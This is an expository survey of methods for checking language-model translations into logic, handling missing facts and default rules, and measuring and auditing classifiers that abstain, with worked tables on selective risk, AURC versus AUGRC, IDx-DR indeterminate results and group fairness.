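In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small open models translate English sentences into logic. On three standard sets of simple reasoning problems, 66% to 74% of the translations matched the reference. On a new set of longer sentences, only 23% did. Of the 3,000 translations of these longer sentences, 1,288 were malformed, which software can detect. Another 1,020 were well-formed but did not match, and a solver would have processed them normally. Larger models may do better, but the study did not include any.

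A language model is a poor judge of such translations. For the longer sentences, the best one accepted 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the formulas with one deliberate mistake. Another method translated each formula into English and back into logic, then checked that the two formulas matched. It rejected 99% of the wrong formulas but accepted fewer than 1% of the correct ones.

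FOL-Proof checks a translation without asking a language model for a verdict:

1. A hand-built grammar of English lists the possible readings of the sentence. "Every student read a book", for example, could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one.
2. A fixed program turns each reading that it supports into a formula.
3. A solver checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these.
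4. The system certifies the formula if it finds a match. It rejects the formula only if it has searched every supported reading without finding one, and otherwise abstains.

On 2,000 of the longer sentences, half with a correct formula and half with an altered one, it made no mistakes and never abstained. Clark and Katz then let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in it. The table compares this with using the first translation that the program could run:

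| Problem set | Answered, unchecked | Accuracy, unchecked | Answered, certified | Accuracy, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 90% | 85% | 26% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 96% | 88% | 70% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 52% | 99% | 57% | 100% |

Coverage can fall sharply because one uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being certified, a problem with 20 sentences would be fully certified only about 36% of the time.

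A certificate shows that a formula matches a reading the grammar allows, which may not be the reading the writer intended. FOL-Proof certified some translations of sentences like "Some claimant is not eligible" as "No claimant is eligible". Clark and Katz describe this reading as coherent but not what speakers would ordinarily mean. In a benefits policy, it would make every claimant ineligible. The perfect accuracy in these tests may not carry over to legal text, because the test sentences are much simpler than those in a statute and each problem set needed its own configuration.

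*SymDiag* (2026) describes another way to detect errors, by translating each step in a model's reasoning twice, independently, and flagging steps where the two translations conflict. This method requires no grammar, but it cannot detect a mistake that both translations share.

### Putting the result back into words

Solvers often prove a claim by showing that its opposite is impossible, so the output "unsatisfiable" can mean that the claim holds. A language model reporting this result can get it backwards. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open models correct solver verdicts to report. Even without any attempt to mislead them, the models reversed 4 of 240 conclusions, all from Llama 3.1 8B. Misleading text next to the verdict or inside the formula caused far more reversals, and warnings in the prompt did not prevent them all.

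The remedy is to have ordinary software state the conclusion directly from the verdict. Huang and Deng prove that this eliminates reversals if the original translation was right. A designer using the AWS service could write one sentence for each result and fill in the missing fact where necessary: "Your eligibility depends on whether you work full-time." This would also prevent a model from reporting "could be true" as "is true", an error that a test with only two verdicts cannot reveal.

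### Reading "consistent" as "eligible"

A designer can build the same error into the pipeline. In *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates a patient's record and a trial's entry criteria into formulas, uses a solver to check whether they can all be true together, and returns "eligible" if they can. A patient whose record gives no age therefore passes a minimum age of 18, just as a 52-year-old does, because nothing in the record contradicts the criterion. The AWS service would return "satisfiable" for the patient with no recorded age, and its two scenarios would show that the result depends on the age.

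Qu and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can make the solver overestimate eligibility. In their improved version, a language model adds facts that the record implies. In one example, a trial accepts only patients with a score of at least 3 on the ECOG scale, where higher scores mean greater disability. According to the record, which has no ECOG score, the patient walks independently and can shop for groceries. The model infers a score of 0 or 1, which is below the minimum, so the system returns "ineligible".

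With this step, the system rejected 76% of ineligible patients in data from 2023, up from 69%, averaged over three models. It also accepted fewer eligible patients, 76% instead of 79%. On data from 2021, overall accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. In a separate test, the researchers weakened the evidence in the records but kept the facts that determined eligibility, and the added step reduced wrong "eligible" results from 15 to 2.

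The added step helps only if the record contains clues to a missing fact. If a decisive fact is missing and nothing in the record hints at it, the system still outputs "eligible". The tests could not measure this properly because they included only patients labeled eligible or ineligible. Qu and colleagues recommend abstaining or referring a case to a person when the evidence is incomplete, but their system has no such output.

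The system could also use the solver to check whether the known facts are consistent with the patient failing at least one criterion. If they are consistent with both passing and failing, the answer would be "undecided". Applied strictly, this rule could leave almost everyone undecided, since records rarely list all the diseases a patient does not have. The designer would have to specify when the system can treat an unrecorded disease as absent, for example after the patient has completed a questionnaire about previous illnesses. If clinicians will review every match, counting missing facts in the patient's favor may be sensible, as long as they know that "eligible" means only "not ruled out".

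### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Some systems take facts from a language model's own knowledge instead of a document. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ask the model separately whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. If the model can do only one, the system accepts that answer. The system abstains if the model can do neither, which is a gap in its knowledge, or if it does both, which is a conflict.

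The researchers tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. They compared it with asking once whether the answer was true or false. Accuracy is again macro-F1, here on the answered cases only:

| Models | Test | Macro-F1, one question | Macro-F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
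| Larger | GPQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| Larger | SimpleQA | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |
| Smaller | GPQA | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% |
| Smaller | SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% |

These are modest gains for declining 41% to 50% of the cases. The single-question method answered every case, so the comparison does not show whether asking two questions works better than using a simple confidence score to decline the same number of cases. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

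The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims (conflicts) and could do neither for about 11% (gaps). But these rates depended heavily on the model. On SimpleQA, GPT models produced conflicts in 59% of cases and almost no gaps, while Claude models produced conflicts in 20% and gaps in 30%. A conflict may therefore reflect a model's tendency to agree with whatever it is asked rather than contradictory knowledge. A designer who wants to handle gaps and conflicts differently should first test the model on claims where the evidence is known to be missing or contradictory.

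The method then passes the model's answers to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not make every statement provable. The method stores each answer so that it stays the same throughout a proof. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete with a language model as its source of facts. Their result applies to the reasoning and does not guarantee that the model's answers are true.

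They also applied the method to 228 statements about medicines. Applying the rules produced 712 more statements, and the system found 92 conflicts between these inferred statements and the model's answers. One rule had led to the conclusion that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions did not spread to unrelated conclusions.

### Default reasoning without a solver

Language models would have less need of a solver if they could handle rules with exceptions on their own. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 standard patterns from default logic, each with 20 versions in ordinary words and 20 with invented ones. One question asked whether "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" support the tentative conclusion that Mary is not an adult, and the expected answer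 was yes.

On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the expected answer about 96% of the time, but ten models scored below 60%. Asking the models that had scored above 75% to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

The high scores may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. The researchers also asked the models whether such conclusions follow deductively. They don't, because "Birds fly" allows exceptions. For the simplest pattern, in which Tweety is a bird and birds fly, the models were right 81% of the time about the tentative conclusion but only 25% about the deductive one. When the rule began with "All", which made the conclusion deductive, they were right 75% of the time. Many models thus seem to treat "birds fly" as "all birds fly".

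A more demanding test gives the model facts one at a time. For *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations about invented creatures and objects, so that models could not rely on training data about real ones such as penguins. After each new fact, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a conclusion held. In the conversations about default rules, it also had to classify the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

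Most models did much better when a new fact supported their earlier answer than when it defeated that answer. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" to in a default-rule conversation, the model gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but corrected its answer in only 20% of cases. The labels also depended on question order, with Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on them falling from 97% to 26% when the question about the fact's effect came before the one about the conclusion.

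Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones when it answered without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning reduced the difference to 1 point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but it had a 67-point difference in the default-rule conversations, so reasoning alone does not reliably solve the problem.

A solver for default rules withdraws a defeated conclusion, but the solver in the AWS service uses ordinary deductive logic, which does not. Suppose the handbook makes full-time employees with over 12 months' service eligible for parental leave, and later excludes contractors. If a language model translates both sentences as strict rules, the solver returns "impossible" for a full-time contractor with 18 months' service. It will also infer that any full-time employee with 18 months' service is not a contractor, although nobody has established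 that.

To prevent this, the designer can add "and is not a contractor" to the first rule. The solver will then return "satisfiable" for every employee who does not mention their contract, and the chatbot will have to ask about it. With a default rule, the chatbot would not have to ask most employees, but it would approve some contractors who did not mention their status.

### Sound but misleading

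In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) object that a conclusion can follow from true premises and still mislead people. Suppose a fact-checking system knows only that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It can prove that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up by 10%, because "A or B" follows from A. Most readers would infer that other countries might face an increase, though the system has no evidence of that. The system can also prove that tariffs for France will go up if interest rates do not fall. Readers tend to infer that the tariffs will not go up if rates do fall.

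The parental-leave chatbot could mislead an employee in the same way. "You are eligible if you work full-time" follows from the policy, but a part-time employee will probably conclude that they are not eligible. That is the policy's only rule, so it doesn't determine whether part-time employees are eligible.

Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences readers are likely to draw from a claim, then checking each one with logic. The more inferences fail the check, the lower the claim's score. They reject simply showing users the proof, because many people would not read it or would not notice what the wording implies. The proposal is untested, and a language model could miss an important inference or invent one that no reader would draw.

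The objection is right that soundness is not enough for fact-checking, but the proposed method still needs a solver to discover that the claim about other European countries has no support. Replacing the solver with a language model would also give up the guarantee of soundness. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that soundness is only probable with a learned judge, and that even strong judges wrongly accept too many answers to meet the paper's target of less than 1% violations.

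A system that answers a narrow range of questions can also avoid much of the problem by using fixed sentences, which people can check in advance for misleading implications. For the part-time employee, the chatbot could add, "The policy does not specify whether part-time employees are eligible." A solver can support that sentence by showing that neither answer follows from the rules, but someone still has to check that the handbook also leaves the question open.

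## Measuring a system that can abstain

Whether a system withholds an answer because its rules leave the question open or because a score is too low, a test of it has to count four outcomes. Suppose a benefits classifier would make 100 errors in 1,000 claims if it answered them all. It declines 200 claims, among them 70 that it would have got wrong:

| | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is right | 770 | 130 (needlessly declined) |
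| Its answer is wrong | 30 | 70 (rightly declined) |

Three rates follow from the table:

```
selective risk            =  30 / 800    =  3.75%
errors per case received  =  30 / 1,000  =  3.0%
right answers lost        = 130 / 900    =  14.4%
```

Selective risk matters to a claimant who has received an answer. Errors per case received matter to an agency that has to correct its mistakes, but this rate falls whenever a system answers less, even if it chooses badly which cases to decline. It therefore helps to compare the classifier with two others that also decline 200 claims:

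| How the system chooses | Errors among 800 answers | Selective risk | Errors per case received | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80 | 10% | 8% | 180 |
| By this classifier's score | 30 | 3.75% | 3% | 130 |
| Ideally | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Even ideal declining loses 100 right answers, because there are only 100 errors to decline.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe an overall measure, the share of cases that a system either answers correctly or declines when it would have been wrong. Here that is 840 of 1,000, or 84%. The same classifier would score 90% if it never declined. The measure counts a needless referral the same as a wrong decision, so it doesn't suit an agency that would accept five referrals to avoid one error.

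To fill in the "Declined" column, testers need the answer that the system would have given. A classifier with a threshold computes this answer even when it declines, so testers only have to record it. If a language model writes "I don't know", testers have to ask again and forbid abstention, and the model may then answer differently than it would have the first time. A rule-based system that declines has no answer to record, so testers judge it by whether the premises leave the question open rather than by whether a guess would have been wrong.

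### The risk-coverage curve

The table describes a single threshold. To compare all thresholds, testers sort the cases from most to least confident, accept them one at a time in that order, and plot the selective risk against the coverage at each step. If the confidence score is informative, the curve starts low and rises to the overall error rate. Declining at random gives a flat line at that rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as a baseline. A rule-based system usually has no threshold to vary, so it appears as a single point on the plot.

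The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average of the selective risks:

AURC = (1/n) · Σ (errors among the k most confident cases) / k, for k = 1 to n

Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage at random.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when only that answer is accepted and at least 50% when the top two are, however good the rest of the ranking is. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds almost 11 times as much to the area as one in 500th place.

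An alternative measure plots errors per case received, called generalized risk. An error on the case ranked most confident counts only about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. The area under this curve is the AUGRC.

Lower is better for both areas, but a system that does better on one can do worse on the other. Suppose two classifiers each rank 20 claims. Classifier A makes two errors, in 1st and 20th place, and classifier B makes three, in 9th, 10th and 11th place. AUROC in the table below is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

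| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AURC | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.079 |

B makes more errors and ranks them slightly worse, yet its AURC is much better. The AUGRC cannot do this, because with accuracy *a* it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

and an improvement in either accuracy or AUROC always lowers it. It is also the probability that, if we draw two cases at random, the first is an error and ranks above the second. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both cases are errors or that an error outranks a right answer, but that probability is twice as large.

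The problem also occurs with real data. On the CIFAR-10 images, Traub and colleagues found a method that was more accurate and ranked its errors better than another but had a worse AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, were mostly responsible for the worse score. The images in question were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so the AURC may partly penalize a classifier for mistakes in the test set. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

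### What later studies use

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) uses the AUGRC as its main outcome, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses it to choose between models. *ShiftGuard* (2026) still reports the AURC, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary.

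Like the selective-classification gap, both areas normally weight every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even when one's errors are far more serious. The AUGRC can account for this difference if testers weight errors by severity instead of counting them, which its definition allows.

Both areas also average over thresholds that nobody would use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a system can have the better area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, but do worse at 80%. An agency whose caseworkers can review 20% of claims should compare systems at 80% coverage. An area is more useful to researchers who don't know where others will set the threshold.

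Small choices in the calculation can also affect the results. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* warns that a different rule for adding up the area can change which model ranks first. When cases have the same score, both it and *ShiftGuard* average over all possible orders, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the file. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reproduced an earlier study that did not state the range of coverage for its AURC. The reproduction computed the area over the full range and again up to 73.7% coverage. For one model, the original finding held only with the shorter range.

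### Why accurate models look good at abstaining

A system can improve its selective risk without getting any better at recognizing its errors. Suppose two models each decline 60% of the cases they would get wrong and 20% of those they would get right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers all 1,000 cases | 80% | 95% |
| Errors declined | 120 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Right answers declined | 160 of 800 | 190 of 950 |
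| Coverage | 72% | 78% |
| Selective risk | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUGRC | 0.068 | 0.016 |

Model B has higher coverage, a quarter of the selective risk and a much better AUGRC, entirely because it is more accurate. Its score separates right from wrong answers no better than Model A's. A caseworker might think Model B is worse at abstaining, because its answers were already right on 86% of the claims it refers, compared with 57% for Model A.

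Some researchers have tried to remove the effect of accuracy from the AURC by subtracting the area that an ideal ranking would achieve, but according to Traub and colleagues, the result is still sensitive to accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot note that others recommend AUROC instead. AUROC measures only the ranking, not how often the system is right, so a report should also give accuracy.

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a system will reach a required accuracy at a given coverage. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had eight small language models rank possible diagnoses. For the rarest diseases, the best model put the right diagnosis first in only 4.6% of cases. One model's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But with so few right answers, even a perfect confidence ranking gives at most 46% accuracy at 10%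 coverage. A clinic that requires 50% accuracy needs a better model, lower coverage or a lower target.

### Patients without a result

Medical studies have long had to decide what to do with cases that a test could not judge. IDx-DR is a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in any field of medicine. For the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, compared its output with expert readings for 852 patients. IDx-DR returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of them:

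| IDx-DR output | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

"Disease" here means more than mild retinopathy. The trial's observed sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the system detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears) leave out the bottom row. Including it changes the figures, and by how much depends on what "no result" counts as:

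| How "no result" counts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| As a wrong answer | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| As "disease detected" | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| As "disease not detected" | 83.2% | 89.9% |

Among patients with a result, the trial met its target of a sensitivity above 85%. If every missing result counts as wrong, the sensitivity is below that target.

For the same software output, the right row depends on what the clinic does next. According to a copy of the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a patient without a result should always be retested immediately or referred to an eye specialist. If the clinic refers all 33, the ten with the disease reach a specialist and the effective sensitivity is 88.0%. If it sends them home as though the test had found nothing, the figure is 83.2%.

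Abràmoff and colleagues also report a "worst case" sensitivity of 80.7%, but that concerns 40 patients who had no complete expert reading, not the 33 whom IDx-DR declined. The FDA summary in places puts the number of declined patients at 38, but it also counts ten with the disease among them, so the sensitivities above would not change.

Leaving out 4% of patients makes a modest difference, but the share left out can be much larger outside a trial. The trial's operators could retake photographs, and they dilated the pupils of 23.6% of patients. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026) tested the system in a German diabetes hospital without dilation and allowed no retakes after the software rejected an image. IDx-DR classified only 63.4% of 875 patients. Its four-level grade exactly matched the eye doctor's for 54.2% of the patients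 it classified, but for only 34.2% of all patients the doctor examined.

Staff could not obtain images for 10.5% of patients overall and for 37% of those with severe retinopathy in the left eye. A study that excludes patients without a result can therefore leave out many of those who most need treatment.

Under STARD, the main reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results. An example in the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* counts indeterminate results as errors, so an unclear result in a patient with appendicitis counts as negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the same conservative count and a three-row table like the one above. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* adds that unreadable results belong in a separate table from valid but inconclusive ones.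 STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI systems, keeps STARD's core principles, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

The three-row table is more useful than stating the counting rule, because a clinic can use the table to calculate the figures for its own fallback.

### Removing one premise at a time

In a rule-based system, testers can create an undecidable case by deleting a fact. Take these rules for dismissed workers:

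```
eligible(x)   ←  ¬misconduct(x), enough_weeks(x)
¬eligible(x)  ←  misconduct(x)
¬eligible(x)  ←  ¬enough_weeks(x)
```

Not every deletion should produce "unknown":

| Complete file | Conclusion | Misconduct finding deleted | Weeks worked deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misconduct, enough weeks | Eligible | Unknown | Unknown |
| Misconduct, enough weeks | Ineligible | Unknown | Ineligible |
| No misconduct, too few weeks | Ineligible | Ineligible | Unknown |
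| Misconduct, too few weeks | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |

The test has five steps:

1. Run the system on a complete file and check the conclusion against the law.
2. Choose a fact, and run the file with each value that the fact could have. If the conclusion is always the same, it should survive the deletion. Otherwise, the expected result is "unknown".
3. Delete the fact, without replacing it with "false" or zero, and compare the result with the expected one.
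4. Restore the fact and check that the original conclusion returns.
5. Repeat with the other facts, and then with pairs of facts.

Deleting facts in pairs matters because one fact can hide the absence of another. In the last row of the table, either fact alone makes the worker ineligible, so the system should return "unknown" only when both are deleted. A file with 20 facts requires 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, which a computer can usually run quickly.

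Different faults produce different patterns of results. If the system treats a missing misconduct finding as "no misconduct", it finds the worker in the second row eligible when that finding is deleted. If it requires a complete form before deciding anything, it returns "unknown" for all eight deletions, four of them unnecessarily.

A subtler fault is abstaining when the missing fact would not change the conclusion. Suppose one rule grants a travel allowance to full-time workers and another grants it to workers who are not full-time. A logic program with no entry for a worker's hours cannot apply either rule, so it answers "unknown" even though every worker qualifies. Step 2 reveals the fault because both possible values of the missing fact give the same conclusion.

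Restoring the fact tests whether the system starts each run afresh. It may instead have stored the "unknown" from the previous run, or written an assumption such as "no misconduct" into the file, where it now contradicts the restored finding.

The expected result in step 2 assumes that the rules require proof. If the legislature wants workers to be eligible unless someone shows misconduct, the conclusion should remain after the deletion. Testers should then add a misconduct finding and check that the conclusion disappears. Rules about missing information, such as one that greets a person of unknown gender as "Customer", also need an expected result written by hand. To test for conflicts, testers add a fact that contradicts an existing one and check that the system reports a contradiction rather than a gap.

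### Paired cases

Each deletion that should produce "unknown" creates a pair of nearly identical cases, one decidable and one not. Scoring the pair as a unit, so that it counts only if the system answers the complete case correctly and declines the other, defeats simple strategies:

| Strategy | Complete cases answered correctly | Incomplete cases declined | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, and knows the rules perfectly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
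| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Declines half of all cases at random, otherwise answers perfectly | 50% | 50% | 25% |

An ordinary average would give all three systems 50%. Pairing also keeps a system from relying on the topic. If all the undecidable questions in a test are about medicine and all the decidable ones are about geography, a model can score well by declining medical questions.

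A paired score also shows when a system's abstentions have little to do with the question. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic science questions that had a correct option, so it could have got at most 37% of the pairs right.

The incomplete case is still shorter or has a blank field, and a system could use this as a clue. Testers can control for it with a third version that lacks an irrelevant fact, such as the weeks worked by someone dismissed for misconduct. A system that abstains whenever it sees a gap will wrongly decline to decide this version. Without such a control, a model might recognize AbstentionBench's shortened mathematics problems from their length alone.

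For a trained classifier, testers should replace the decisive field's value with the filler used in practice for missing data. Even with a score that predicts errors well, the classifier may still decide the incomplete files instead of abstaining.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with systems that rank candidate answers. They compared two confidence signals, the top candidate's score and its margin over the runner-up. Suppose the top two candidates score 0.9 and 0.7 in one case, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another. The margin is 0.2 in both, so it doesn't reflect the lower scores in the second case, which may mean that no candidate fits.

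In several tests, the margin was the better signal of whether the top candidate was right. When Exomiser, a tool for diagnosing genetic diseases, answered only the 10% of cases with the largest margins, its accuracy on the rarest diseases rose from 13.3% to 29.0%, while the top score gave no usable threshold. The researchers then hid correct candidates in other ranking tasks, so that some cases had no valid answer. The margin was the worst of three signals for detecting those cases when the task was to find scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. A system that has to recognize both its own mistakes and unanswerable cases may therefore need two scores, and a test with only answerable cases would not reveal that need.

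With a language model, testers delete the sentence that contains the decisive fact and check that no other sentence implies it. They should run each version several times, because the model may abstain on one attempt and answer on the next. Recording whether the model names the missing fact also helps, because "I can't decide without knowing why the employer dismissed you" is much better evidence that it detected the gap than "I'm not sure".

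### A minimal report

For the classifier at the start of this section, a minimal report could look like this:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 77% to 82% |
| Selective risk | 30 of 800 (3.75%) | 2.6% to 5.3% |
| Under-abstention: errors not declined | 30 of 100 (30%) | 22% to 40% |
| Over-abstention: right answers declined | 130 of 900 (14%) | 12% to 17% |

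The intervals assume that the threshold was fixed before the test and that the cases are independent. If several images come from one patient, testers should resample whole patients. The breast-ultrasound study does this 5,000 times to compare two ways of deferring cases, and its researchers recorded their plan before looking at the outcomes. It also reports how many malignant cases the system accepted and classified as benign at a fixed threshold, which an overall error rate would not show. Testers should also report results for different groups of people.

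The report should also break down the abstentions by reason. Suppose the 200 declined claims divide as follows:

| Reason | Declined | Would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 120 | 45 |
| Decisive fact missing | 50 | 20 |
| Unlike the training data | 30 | 5 |

The classifier would have been wrong on only 5 of the 30 unfamiliar claims, so the novelty filter may be too strict. It would also have guessed correctly on 30 of the 50 claims with a missing fact, but it had no basis for deciding them, so those correct guesses don't suggest that it abstained too often. The paired test is the better check on whether it declined the right ones.

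Finally, the report should state what happened to the declined claims and how often that outcome was wrong. If caseworkers decide all 200 and get 5% wrong, they add 10 errors to the classifier's 30, making 40 per 1,000 claims. If the agency closes undecided claims without payment, every eligible claimant among the 200 loses the benefit, but the classifier's selective risk is still 3.75%.

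## Auditing whether abstentions are justified and fair

The measures in the previous section show how often a classifier declined claims and how many of its answers would have been wrong. They don't show whether declining a particular claimant was justified. An auditor has to establish that the system could not decide the declined cases, that the burden of abstention does not fall mainly on one group, and that the records explain each abstention.

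### Whether the system could have decided

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, distinguish two grounds for abstaining. One is that the classifier was trained on too few similar cases. If *K* of *N* similar past claimants were eligible, a standard Bayesian estimate of the next one's chance of being eligible is (*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2). This estimate is 20% if none of 3 were eligible and about 1% if none of 100 were, although the observed rate is zero in both cases.

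The classifier may also decline because it has seen many similar cases and their outcomes were evenly split. If 50 of 100 people with identical records turned out to be eligible, either prediction for the whole group would be wrong half the time. A score near 0.5 can result from an even split or from too few similar cases, so the auditor should also count the training cases that resemble the declined one.

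Abstaining when there are too few similar cases tends to affect minorities most. In the Adult census dataset, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer with identical records, compared with 9% of white people. O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier that decides such cases using evidence from broader groups and abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers. This avoids penalizing people for being unusual, but it judges them partly by people who differ from them in some recorded way.

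### How abstention widens gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that abstention can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups. Suppose a classifier processes 900 claims from year-round workers and 100 from seasonal ones:

| Workers | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Declined, would be right | Declined, would be wrong |
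|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-round | 690 | 10 | 150 | 50 |
| Seasonal | 15 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The overall figures suggest that abstention works well:

| Workers | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy on accepted claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 95.3% | 74% |
| Year-round | 93.3% | 98.6% | 78% |
| Seasonal | 45.0% | 37.5% | 40% |

The classifier declines to decide more of the claims from seasonal workers, and it is less accurate on the ones it decides. A threshold removes the least confident answers, which helps a group only if the more confident answers about that group are more accurate. That can fail when the classifier relies on a shortcut. It might have learned to treat a long gap between jobs as a sign of ineligibility, which works for most people. Seasonal workers normally have long gaps even when they are eligible, so the classifier becomes more confident in the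 wrong answer as the gap gets longer.

Jones and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and nobody may have diagnosed these patients yet.

To analyze how abstention affects a group's accuracy, the researchers counted the confidence of each right answer as positive and of each wrong one as negative. If these values form a symmetric bell curve, raising the confidence threshold for answering improves accuracy for groups that were above 50% before any abstention and worsens it for groups that were below 50%.

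Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage, the share of cases the classifier answered, fell. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell in a test on hair color in celebrity photographs, and both rose and fell in three others. In the fifth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting average coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

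An auditor can use a comparison from the paper to separate the effect of abstention from a classifier's existing weakness on a group. The auditor keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier did, but selects them at random without regard to group. In the example, that means keeping 705 of the 885 right answers and 35 of the 115 wrong ones. Seasonal workers' accuracy would then be about 68% instead of the actual 37.5%, and the difference comes from which claims the classifier declined.

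### Repairs and later findings

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to do as well as possible on the group on which they did worst. Abstention then consistently improved that group's accuracy, although it still fell slightly short of the random comparison on two datasets. The method requires group labels during training, which an agency may not have.

Another repair is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) takes this approach and lets the designer choose what share of each group's cases to decline. It assumes that whoever receives the declined cases will decide them accurately and fairly.

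That assumption is doubtful. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up only 3% of the training cases. At 90% coverage, the methods passed 38% to 48% of the rarer class to a human. In a second experiment, 226 people classified 150 galaxy images each. Participants who saw a heavily lopsided mix were less accurate on the class they saw most, possibly because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Trained caseworkers may react differently, but an audit should measure their accuracy on the cases deferred to them. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), fairness benchmarks in medical imaging leave out deferral.

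*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that can reject a prediction because it is either uncertain or unfair, and can explain the rejection. Abstaining for uncertainty alone does not ensure fairness. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), it reduced errors, but methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness metrics.

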